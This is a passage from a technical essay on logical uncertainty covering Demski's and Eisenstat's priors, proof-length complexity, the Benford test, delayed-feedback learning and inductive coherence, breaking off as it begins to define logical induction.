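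Something similar can happen to real mathematicians. Under the axiom of choice, it is possible to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. The axiom implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning of this consequence may reduce someone's belief in the axiom. That is a reasonable response to one strange consequence, but it becomes a problem when an adversary searches for strange-sounding consequences and shows only those.

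Demski's main concern is that mathematicians, who rarely face such an adversary, might mislead themselves in the same way. A reasoner has to choose which proofs to look for next, and some orders are misleading. The same tricks also work beyond independent sentences, and can make the reasoner almost certain of a false claim shortly before someone refutes it. The adversary doesn't need much skill, because *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* points out that theorems with less leverage also work. If each proof cuts the odds by only 1%, 69 of them cut the odds in half.

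Demski had hoped it would help to update on the fact that t has a proof, rather than on t itself. His main theorem shows that this version can be manipulated too, under slightly different conditions. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called that model of limited reasoning highly questionable, partly because of this result. Another suggestion came up in a discussion at MIRI. If someone shows you coloured balls from a pit, what you conclude about the rest should depend on how you think that person chooses which ones to show, and the same should be true of theorems. When he wrote the post, Demski hadn't found a good way to model this.

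### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists this kind of manipulation. It is Demski's 2012 process with two changes, as Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) explains.

First, the process throws away a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can check this with a truth table, which may take a very long time but always finishes. The program can therefore compute the prior to any desired accuracy, which was impossible for the original.

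Second, Eisenstat treats the random sequence of sentences as a model of the order in which they will be announced. Suppose "A implies B" is the first theorem anyone proves. The reasoner then updates on the fact that "A implies B" is the first sentence in the sequence, not merely on the fact that A implies B. This leaves the same random process with that sentence already in place, so updating on the announcement is equivalent to adding the sentence as an axiom. In the two-sentence example, A gets 3/8 and B gets 5/8, as in Demski's process, but here the numbers come from a Bayesian update.

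The second change also limits the adversary's power. Let μ(x) be the chance of drawing x on a single draw. If x is still open, the next draw could be x, so the probability of x is at least μ(x), however many theorems the adversary has revealed. The next draw could also be "not x", so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(not x).

We can compare the two kinds of update by extending the example. Suppose there are ten sentences B1 to B10 in place of B, and the adversary reveals that A implies each of them. A Bayesian who started with eleven independent coin tosses is down to 1/1025 for A. Under Eisenstat's prior, suppose that A, the ten Bs and all their negations are equally likely on each draw. Let p(k) be the probability of A while k of the Bs are still open. Of the 2k + 2 draws that would settle something, one puts A in. Another k put in one of the Bs, which leaves k − 1 open. The remaining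 k + 1 rule A out. So

p(k) = (1 + k × p(k−1)) / (2k + 2), with p(0) = 1/2.

This gives 3/8 for one implication, as before, then 7/24 for two and about 0.09 for ten. The adversary still shifts the probability of A a lot, but much less than before.

The probabilities also converge, even for independent sentences. For any sentence x, we can choose a finite set of sentences so large that the process will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before it draws anything outside the set. Only finitely many logical relations can hold within the set, so after some point new announcements reveal no more of them and can hardly change the probability of x. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If they include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

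Eisenstat's prior gives up a lot in exchange, and readers of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) raised several of the problems in the comments. The bounds are very weak for most sentences. The chances on a single draw add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, and the lower bound for every other sentence is below 1%. If weights halve for each extra symbol, a sentence of 100 symbols has a weight of around 10^-30, and in practice an adversary can still move its probability up and down almost at will. One commenter concluded that the probability of an unsettled statement carries hardly any meaningful information. The reply was that the probabilities are still consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that they converge. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the current probability.

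The reasoner also never learns that it has an adversary. It assumes that sentences are drawn at random with fixed weights, and it keeps assuming this even after someone has obviously selected the last thousand. Because the process checks so little logic, it can give a positive probability to combinations of sentences that a short proof would rule out. Demski still considered logical induction the gold standard. Logical induction can't be manipulated in this way either, though its probabilities don't come from strict Bayesian updates.

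### Sentences whose proofs are out of reach

Demski explains that if a sentence's proof is far too long for the program to have found, his approximation treats the sentence exactly as if it had no proof. Its probability depends on its weight, the weight of its negation and any connections to other sentences the search has found so far. If the sentence is a general claim, its probability will tend to rise as the program verifies more instances, although Demski adds that making this precise would require further assumptions.

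Sometimes this gives a sensible answer. For example, ten claims can be made about the 87,653rd digit of π, one for each possible value. If the program has proved that exactly one of them is correct, and the ten claims have equal weights, as do their negations, then by symmetry each claim gets probability 1/10.

It is harder to assign a probability to the claim that a 100-digit number N is prime. For someone who hasn't tried dividing N by anything, the right answer is about 1 in 230. If the program has found no connections, and the claim and its negation have equal weights, it gives 1/2. If it then proves that N being prime implies that 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on for the first ten primes, but still hasn't done any of the divisions, this is the case of A and the ten Bs, and the probability falls to about 0.09. With the first hundred primes it falls to about 0.01. The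 program's probabilities depend on how many implications the search happens to have found, not on how common primes are.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates the problem of assigning probabilities that respect logical relations from the problem of assigning probabilities that match how often similar claims are true. Demski designed his scheme for the first problem.

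A later version, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes, draws random programs that print lists of sentences, instead of drawing the sentences one at a time. A short program can print a long list that follows a pattern, which might help this version pick up regularities. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it does so less well than Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. The argument is only a sketch, with an acknowledged hole at the end.

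## What does it cost to enumerate proofs?

Proof enumeration means listing all strings of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof. It eventually finds every proof, but the number of strings grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^100, or about 8 × 10^169, strings of length 100. A machine that checked 10^18 strings a second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers perform arithmetic operations, would need about 2.5 × 10^144 years to check them all. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

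In a year, this machine would get through the strings of up to 15 symbols. A machine a million times faster would get as far as 18. Neither would reach a proof of "1+1=2". If S stands for "the successor of", the main lines of the proof are

S0+S0=S(S0+0), S0+0=S0, S0+S0=SS0.

That is 31 symbols, including the two commas but not the axioms or the steps that apply them to these numbers. The first machine would take about 10^27 years to enumerate the strings of length 31.

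A better program would build only sequences that obey the rules of proof. But the number of valid proofs also grows exponentially with length, because one can always add another correct but pointless line.

### Gödel's question

These figures are for a machine that tries every candidate, and some problems can be solved much faster. Testing whether a 100-digit number is prime by dividing it by every number up to its square root could take 10^50 divisions. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test that always runs in polynomial time, and ordinary computers can now test such numbers almost instantly.

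Gödel wondered whether proof search has a similar shortcut in a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006) reprints in translation. Let T(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel asked how fast T(n) grows. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. We would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, further thought about the question would be pointless.

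Gödel considered this quite possible. The only lower bound he knew was that T(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and other finite problems had turned out to have large shortcuts. Urquhart says in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter, which came to light only around 1989, can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, a program can easily check that 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 equals Mersenne's number 2^67 − 1, although mathematicians took centuries to find those factors. The question of whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols is also in NP, because checking a proof is quick.

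Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. This is true even for the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He also proved Gödel's claim that T(n), the time this decision takes, grows at least in proportion to n. That lower limit is far below the exponential time needed to try every possible proof.

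If P equals NP, some program can find proofs of up to n symbols in polynomial time. How useful that program is would depend on the polynomial. If it took n² steps, it could search for proofs of up to a million symbols in 10^12 steps, which would take a laptop minutes. If it took n^100 steps, searching for proofs of up to 100 symbols would take 10^200 steps, more than trying every string.

Most researchers suspect that P does not equal NP, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). If they are right, every program takes longer than polynomial time on some sentences, but not necessarily exponential time. A method that took 50^√n steps would not be polynomial, yet for n = 100 it would take only 50^10, or about 10^17, steps, which the machine above would finish in a tenth of a second.

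Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, argues against Gödel's optimism. His first premise is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together. His second is that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a sentence has a proof of moderate length. He concludes that no feasible method can reliably decide this. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is a generalisation from experience that nobody has proved.

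Experience is now a less reliable guide. Computer scientists had widely believed the exponential time hypothesis, according to which the worst cases of another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, take exponential time. Each condition in a 3-SAT problem requires at least one of three simple statements to be true, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have refuted the hypothesis with a method that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, counts the solutions exactly in less than exponential time. A computer has checked a version of the proof written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. But Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that no independent expert had validated it, and that the reviewers, who include two of the hypothesis's originators,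 asked people not to treat their involvement as certification.

Even if the refutation is correct, it doesn't settle P versus NP, because the method still takes more than polynomial time. It also doesn't necessarily make proof search fast, because translating a proof search into 3-SAT makes the problem larger, which could cancel the speedup.

### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Gödel's question limits the length of the proof. If PA is consistent, no calculation from the length of a theorem always gives a limit large enough to include a proof, so a program cannot use such a limit to determine when to stop looking.

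No computable function f guarantees that every theorem of PA with m symbols has a proof of at most f(m) symbols. If one did, a program could decide whether PA proves a sentence of m symbols by computing f(m) and checking every string of up to f(m) symbols. If none was a proof of the sentence, it would not be a theorem. A program could then also build a completion of PA, which is known to be impossible.

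*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) draws the same conclusion for first-order logic. A limit does exist for each m, because only finitely many theorems have m symbols, and the longest of their shortest proofs sets the limit. But *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) derives a bound of this kind and confirms that it is uncomputable. So however fast a computable function grows, some theorems have no proof within the length it allows.

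A short theorem can have a very long proof. One example is the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 10^100 symbols." If PA is consistent, it can prove this sentence, since there are only finitely many strings to rule out. But Buss reports a result of Pudlak's that, in a suitable formalisation, the length of the shortest proof of the corresponding sentence for n symbols grows at least as fast as n/(log n)². For n = 10^100 that is roughly 10^95 symbols, unless the constant factor is tiny, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

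Yet anyone who trusts PA should be almost certain of this sentence. If we add "PA is consistent" as an axiom, the proof takes a few lines. A program that waits for a proof in PA itself will never get one, so it needs some other way to assign the sentence a good probability.

The theorem about f doesn't imply that any famous conjecture has a long proof. Pudlak says that researchers can establish large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. As far as anyone knows, Goldbach's conjecture could have a proof of a few pages.

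### Checking coherence without arithmetic

Coherence takes a lot of computation even for a reasoner who never considers numbers or uses "for every". Suppose all the reasoner's sentences are built from atomic sentences, which have no internal structure, using "and", "or" and "not". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson asked when a list of probabilities for such sentences is consistent. For example, if A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.3, then "A implies B" can't have probability 0.6. The probability that A is true and B is false must be at least 0.5, so "A implies B" can have probability at most 0.5.

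The stated probabilities are consistent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the possible assignments of true and false so that the assignments making each sentence true have a combined weight equal to its stated probability. For 300 atomic sentences, there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, assignments.

Again, it may not be necessary to go through every truth assignment. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, show that if any weighting of assignments gives m stated probabilities, then one that uses at most m + 1 assignments does too. So someone who claims that 20 probabilities are consistent can prove it with a list of at most 21 weighted assignments, which is easy to check. The problem is therefore in NP, and they prove that it is NP-complete.

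The proof uses the problem of colouring a network of points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For each point, it assigns probability 1/3 to each of the sentences "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". It assigns probability 1 to the rules that no point has two colours and that joined points don't share a colour.

Suppose these probabilities are consistent. The three colours of each point exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so in every assignment with positive weight, each point has exactly one colour. Any such assignment is therefore a correct colouring. Conversely, if there is a correct colouring, we can cycle its colours to get two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three gives the stated probabilities. So the probabilities are consistent exactly when the network has a correct colouring, and deciding whether it has one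 is NP-complete.

Each rule here involves only two atomic sentences. If every sentence had to be simply true, a program could check a list of these rules in polynomial time, so the fractional probabilities make this version hard. However, Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for sentences that involve at most two atomic sentences each and have no circular connections between them.

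It is also easy to produce consistent probabilities when nothing is known, for instance by treating the atomic sentences as independent coin tosses. It becomes harder when the probabilities must also fit what the reasoner has proved. Eisenstat's prior runs into this difficulty because deciding whether a new sentence is consistent with the earlier ones, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is NP-complete in general.

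### An optimal algorithm nobody can use

Proof enumeration has already produced one algorithm with a remarkable guarantee. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with any program for a problem and looks for faster ones. His algorithm does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time enumerating proofs. It looks for any that show that some other program always gives the same answers and runs within a certain time limit.
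- It spends another 10% working out these time limits for the input it has been given.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for longer and longer stretches, until one finishes.

Let p be any program that has such a proof, and let t(x) be its proven time limit on input x. Hutter shows that his algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time to compute t(x)) + c

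steps, where c and d depend on p but not on x. Time limits are usually quick to compute, so on large enough inputs the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the best program with a provable time limit. Nobody has to know that program in advance.

The problem is c, which covers the time spent finding the proof. If the proof is l bits long, Hutter estimates c as 40 × 2^(l+1) times a term proportional to l². A proof of 1,000 bits is only about 180 symbols in a 50-symbol alphabet, but it makes c about 10^309. The guarantee becomes informative only for inputs so large that the best program needs a comparable number of steps. Hutter calls his constants "tremendous" and warns that statements about long-run speed can hide them.

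An algorithm can be close to optimal in the long run and still be useless on every input anyone will ever give it. Logical induction's guarantees are also about the long run, so they don't show by themselves that the probabilities it assigns are any good after a feasible amount of computation.

### Finding proofs without enumerating them

Mathematicians find proofs by guessing intermediate results, called lemmas, and proving each one separately, rather than by listing strings. Enumerating every string of 1,000 symbols to find a proof of that length means going through about 10^1699 of them. Choosing the lemmas is the hard part, but if someone supplies one every 10 symbols, the job becomes 100 separate searches through 50^10 strings, which the machine from the start of this section finishes in about ten seconds.

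Programs can now do guided search on a very large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the 13-million-line proof took 11 days, with occasional high-level human guidance. Claude proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them.

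Even at ten symbols a line, the number of possible strings as long as Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 200 million digits. Claude's agents produced about 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while writing the proof, according to the Russian report *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026). That is under 500 tokens for each line of the finished proof.

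This search followed a known proof, though. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof, explains on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that Claude's version follows a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. People had already found the main intermediate steps over several centuries. The result shows that a proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find once those steps are known, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to find a proof when they aren't.

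The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but very hard to read. Human researchers were already nearing a solution, so this search had some guidance too.

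Hutter suggested that better theorem provers could replace brute force and reduce his constants. A scheme for assigning probabilities could also split its time equally between a guided prover and plain enumeration. It would still find every proof, taking at most twice as long as enumeration alone, and would find many far sooner. But Demski's process looks for contradictions among randomly drawn sentences, and training on human mathematics may not help a prover much there. A faster prover would also reduce the number of undecided statements without eliminating them. If it finds no proof of the twin prime conjecture, the reasoner still has to choose a probability for it, such as 0.6 or 0.9.

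## Can settled statements predict unsettled ones?

A reasoner that has no proof of a statement may have settled many others like it. If 25% of those turned out to be true, 0.25 is a sensible probability for the unsettled one. The earlier schemes' guarantees don't require this probability, because they concern only the limit of the successive guesses about each sentence. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Garrabrant says that a common approach to logical uncertainty changes the question by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to the independent statements.

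In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) number all the sentences of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and ask for a program that takes a number N and outputs one probability for sentence N. The program has a time limit that depends on N and never revises its answer. They judge it by the probabilities it gives to an infinite sequence of similar sentences, and it usually has to answer before it could find a proof.

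### The Benford test

Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). For a first digit of 1, that is log10(2), or about 0.301. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. Of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with 1.

The test uses an extremely fast-growing sequence of powers of 3, written 3↑^n 3. The first is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The usual way to find the first digit of 3^k is to multiply k by log10(3) and look at the part after the decimal point, which requires every digit of k. For the third number, k is a tower with one fewer 3, so nobody can write it down. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third number.

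They argue that the only reasonable quick answer to "is it a 1?" is a probability of about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" tend to log10(2) as n grows. Since a program could pass by having 0.301 written into it, they also define a generalised test, which requires the right limit on every sequence that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p, and it has to meet three conditions:

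- ZFC proves or disproves every sentence in it.
- Some program can recognise whether sentence N belongs to it within a shorter time limit, T(N).
- No fast program can pick out members that are true noticeably more or less often than p. If a program of K bits does the picking, the share of provable sentences among the first m it picks must differ from p by less than c × K × √(log log m) / √m, where c is the same for all programs.

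For instance, if c is 1 and a 10-bit program picks a million members, the share must be within about 0.016 of p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that real coin tosses would meet the last condition with probability 1. They assume that the first digits of 3↑^n 3 also meet it, which nobody has proved. In the published version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note that this assumption matters little, because any other sequence that grows fast enough and follows Benford's law would work instead.

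### Searching for a comparison class

The algorithm that passes the generalised test looks for a class of settled sentences to compare sentence N with. It tries every combination of a candidate probability P (0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1) and two programs, X and Y, each shorter than log N bits. X defines a class that contains sentence N. Y selects a part of that class that also contains sentence N, and the algorithm checks whether the frequency there is different.

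For each combination, the algorithm takes the sentences from 1 to N that both programs accept, and searches for a proof or disproof of each one for T(N) steps. It stops counting at the first sentence it can't settle. Suppose it has settled Q sentences by then, and a share F of them were provable. The combination's score is the larger of two numbers:

- the length of X in bits
- |F − P| × √Q / (the length of Y × √(log log Q)).

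Lower scores are better. The first number penalises complicated classes, and the second penalises a P that doesn't match the observed frequency. For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. Then, for each P, it takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and it outputs the P for which this highest score is lowest.

Suppose X is 20 bits long, Y is 10 bits long, and 30% of the settled sentences that both accept are provable. P = 0.3 scores 20 because of the length of X. But P = 0.5 also scores 20 until there are about 2.7 million settled sentences, so this pair of programs can't distinguish the two values before then.

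Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on any irreducible pattern, the algorithm's answers tend to p. The time limit T(N) can be any increasing function between N and 3↑^k N, for some fixed k. The proof uses a program Z that recognises the pattern. If P is very close to p, choosing Z as X keeps the score below some fixed bound C, because no Y can find a part of the pattern with a different frequency. If P is wrong, Z can serve as Y. Any X longer than C bits then immediately scores more than C. Only finitely many are shorter, and any that go on accepting members of the pattern pick out a set whose frequency tends to p. As Q grows, the mismatch with P pushes their scores above C too.

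Not every sensible learning method does this. A June 2015 post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series describes a method inspired by Solomonoff induction that, surprisingly, fails the test.

The running time grows at most in proportion to T(N) × N^4 × log T(N), and the test allows a program exactly this much time to answer. The four factors of N come from the candidate probabilities, the two sets of programs and the earlier sentences. The rest is the time needed to run programs for T(N) steps. N is the sentence's number in the list, not its length. If we list all strings of a 50-symbol alphabet in order of length, a sentence of 100 symbols comes at around number 10^170. Even with T(N) = N, the bound is then more than 10^850 steps. The proof searches are short in this case, and most of the time is spent trying combinations of programs and probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge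 in the published version that the running time isn't practically useful.

The algorithm also needs settled examples. In the original sequence, only the first two numbers can feasibly be computed, and they begin with 2 and 7. A wider class of sentences might supply more examples, but the algorithm stops counting at the first unsettled sentence, so an independent sentence early in the class would block the count forever. *Benford Test with Gaps* proposes a harder test that includes independent sentences. It gives no algorithm that passes, and it proves that a similar but stronger requirement is impossible to meet.

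The algorithm also isn't designed to make its probabilities coherent, even in the limit. If we take a provable sentence and keep adding "not not" to the front, the probabilities the algorithm assigns tend to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues don't know whether the probabilities converge when the starting sentence is independent.

### When the answers arrive late

A reasoner may settle thousands of easy mathematical sentences while an earlier, harder one stays open, so it learns some answers late and out of order. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study how a learner can choose between forecasters in these conditions. They mostly consider random events, because those have well-defined correct probabilities.

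In their main example, one toss of a fair coin determines the first outcome, a second toss determines the next ten, a third the next hundred, and so on. Forecasters must make all their predictions about a toss before learning its result. The loss on each prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Someone who always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 each time, and no other strategy has a lower expected loss. A gambler who always predicts heads has a loss of either 0 or 1 each time.

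Suppose the first five tosses are tails, tails, tails, heads, tails. After three tosses, the gambler has lost 111 points and the careful forecaster 27.75. After the fourth, the gambler has still lost 111, but the careful forecaster has lost 277.75 and is now behind. After the fifth, the gambler has lost 10,111 and the careful forecaster 2,777.75. The lead keeps changing forever because the latest toss always outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If a second gambler always predicts tails, one of the two gamblers does very well on each new toss. To keep up with both, a forecaster would have to favor the correct side on every toss of a fair coin. Average losses therefore don't identify the best forecaster, however long the learner waits.

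Giving later predictions less weight solves this example, but not a similar one in which the blocks grow much faster. Garrabrant and colleagues instead propose an algorithm called EvOp ("eventually optimal"). To compare two forecasters, EvOp counts a prediction on which they clearly differ, then counts no others until that prediction's outcome arrives. In the example, it counts at most one prediction per toss, so the gambler's average loss tends to 0.5 and the careful forecaster's is 0.25. EvOp then copies the forecaster that does best in its least favourable comparison, with a small handicap for forecasters further down the list. If a forecaster on the list gives the correct probabilities on some subsequence of events, and all those outcomes eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to the correct ones with probability 1.

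EvOp achieves this by ignoring nearly all the data. Seeing the results of 20 tosses takes more than 10^19 predictions. When delays grow faster, the bound on the learning time is much worse, because it comes from applying the delay function repeatedly, with more applications for more confidence. If the delay for prediction n is 2^n, five applications starting from 1 give 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling these bounds "weak" is an understatement.

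The later *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) gets a better result in a more favourable setting. It shows that a single learner can handle unbounded delays by adjusting its learning rate, if it knows how late each piece of feedback is and there is a limit on how sharply its loss can change. The coin example still applies, because no forecaster can keep up with both gamblers.

EvOp's guarantee also requires an available forecaster with exactly the right probabilities, and a merely good one is not enough. The guarantee covers random events, whereas mathematical statements are either true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues expected the result to carry over to statements that look random to every polynomial-time forecaster, but they had no satisfactory definition of looking random in this sense. They also had no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation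 to add up to 1.

### Respecting relations before proving them

A good method should also assign probabilities that are consistent with the relations between statements, such as the fact that a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) turns this requirement into a definition.

Call a sequence of sentences efficiently computable if a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. For example, suppose that on each input a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The claims "f(1)=0", "f(2)=0" and so on form such a sequence however slow f is, because writing down a claim about f doesn't require running it. Let P_n(φ) be the probability a method gives to φ on day n, the nth round of its computation. The method is inductively coherent over a theory such as PA if:

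1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. Whenever each sentence in an efficiently computable sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
3. Whenever A_n, B_n and C_n are efficiently computable and the theory proves, for every n, that exactly one of them is true, P_n(A_n) + P_n(B_n) + P_n(C_n) tends to 1.

For the program f, let A_n be "f(n)=0", let B_n be "f(n)=1" and let C_n be "neither A_n nor B_n". The third condition makes the three probabilities add up to almost exactly 1 from some day onwards, so the first two can't add up to noticeably more than 1. This holds even if running f(n) takes far more computation than the method can do on day n.

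The third condition also covers other relations. Suppose A_n and B_n are provably equivalent. Exactly one of "A_n", "not A_n" and "0=1" is true, and exactly one of "B_n", "not A_n" and "0=1" is true. The probabilities in each set therefore have a sum that tends to 1, and subtracting one sum from the other shows that P_n(A_n) − P_n(B_n) tends to 0. This holds even if the shortest proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially with n. A similar argument shows that in any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. Since one sentence repeated forever is an efficiently computable sequence, the probabilities are also coherent in the limit.

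Garrabrant and colleagues show that the version of Demski's scheme that draws random programs is inductively coherent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits this result mainly to Benja Fallenstein. If a short program prints a sequence of theorems, a single draw of that program adds all of them. The theorems stay in once the search is long enough to reject earlier draws that contradict them.

The guarantee is stated in days, and the computation for one day can take exponential time or worse. On day n, the algorithm interprets 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each as programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and looks for proofs of contradiction up to 2^n symbols long. The probability of a sentence is the share of all possible random inputs for which the sentence ends up in the collection. Day 5 has 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible inputs. Sampling them would give a good estimate but would still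 require the proof search, which by day 10 covers proofs up to 1,024 symbols long.

Inductive coherence also does little to make probabilities match frequencies. The probabilities of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π must add up to about 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no reason to expect each to be near 10%.

### Getting both properties at once

MIRI announced the work on delayed answers and inductive coherence in April 2016. It reported that the methods behind one didn't seem to help with the other, and that the two solutions appeared "quite difficult to reconcile". No one knew then whether a single algorithm could have both properties.

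Averaging the two sets of probabilities doesn't work. If one method correctly gives a claim about a digit of π a probability of 10% and the other gives it 50%, the average is 30%. If one method gives two mutually exclusive claims 50% each and the other gives them 80% each, the averages add up to 130%, when the total can't exceed 100%. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, which has both properties because it satisfies a single condition on betting.

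## What does logical induction demand of a reasoner?

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet against it. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, as a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. How much this requires of the reasoner depends on how prices, traders and exploitation are defined.

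### Prices

On day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. As in de Finetti's betting argument, it must then buy or sell shares in φ at P_n(φ) dollars each with anyone who asks, and each share pays $1 if φ is true. A program must compute the prices, but there is no limit on how long it can take for each day.

The definition of a price allows a reasoner to value a claim and its negation at 90 cents each every day, but traders can exploit those prices by selling both.

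The reasoner has to write down its probabilities because otherwise it is hard to tell what it believes. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but with a long enough row of ones they have to count, and it is unclear whether they believed the answer before counting. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in one column of a large spreadsheet each day. Its beliefs on day n are only the probabilities in column n, not anything it could have worked out with more time.

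### Proofs and plausible worlds

A deductive process releases a growing finite set of proved sentences. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The main lines of the proof of "1+1=2" took 31 symbols, so this process won't release that sentence before day 31. Enumerating every string of that length is infeasible in practice, but the definition sets no limit on how long a day lasts.

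A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if its assignments follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence released so far is true in it. Its arithmetic can be wrong. "1+1=2" contains no "and", "or" or "not", so it is false in some plausible worlds until the process has released enough to settle it.

As the process releases more theorems, fewer worlds remain plausible. If it eventually releases every theorem of PA, the worlds that stay plausible forever are the completions of PA. Each independent sentence is true in some completions and false in others, so the value of its shares is never settled.

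### Traders

A trader has a strategy for each day, which gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues write the strategy for day n as

T_n = ξ_1 × (φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k × (φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

Each bracket stands for buying one share, where the trader receives φ_i and pays its price. The multiplier ξ_i is the number of shares, and a negative number means selling. The multipliers can be formulas that combine fractions and current or past prices using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero.

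Suppose a share of "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents and a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader who trusts arithmetic but doubts Goldbach's conjecture buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, for a net cost of $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. If arithmetic works as usual and Goldbach's conjecture is false, the trader ends up $1.53 ahead. If the conjecture is true, the trader pays out a dollar on it and ends up 53 cents ahead. But in a world that is still plausible early on, where "1+1=2" is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader is down $6.47.

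Some traders can profit without estimating whether any sentence is true. One of them compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, each in a quantity equal to the price difference. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of one and sells a tenth of a share of the other, gaining 1 cent. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world. If the gap stays at 10 cents forever, the trader gains a cent every day.

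A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The trader doesn't have to compute the prices, because its strategy is a formula that refers to them. It must compute anything else it uses, such as a digit of π or whether a certain theorem has been proved, within the same time limit.

### What counts as exploitation

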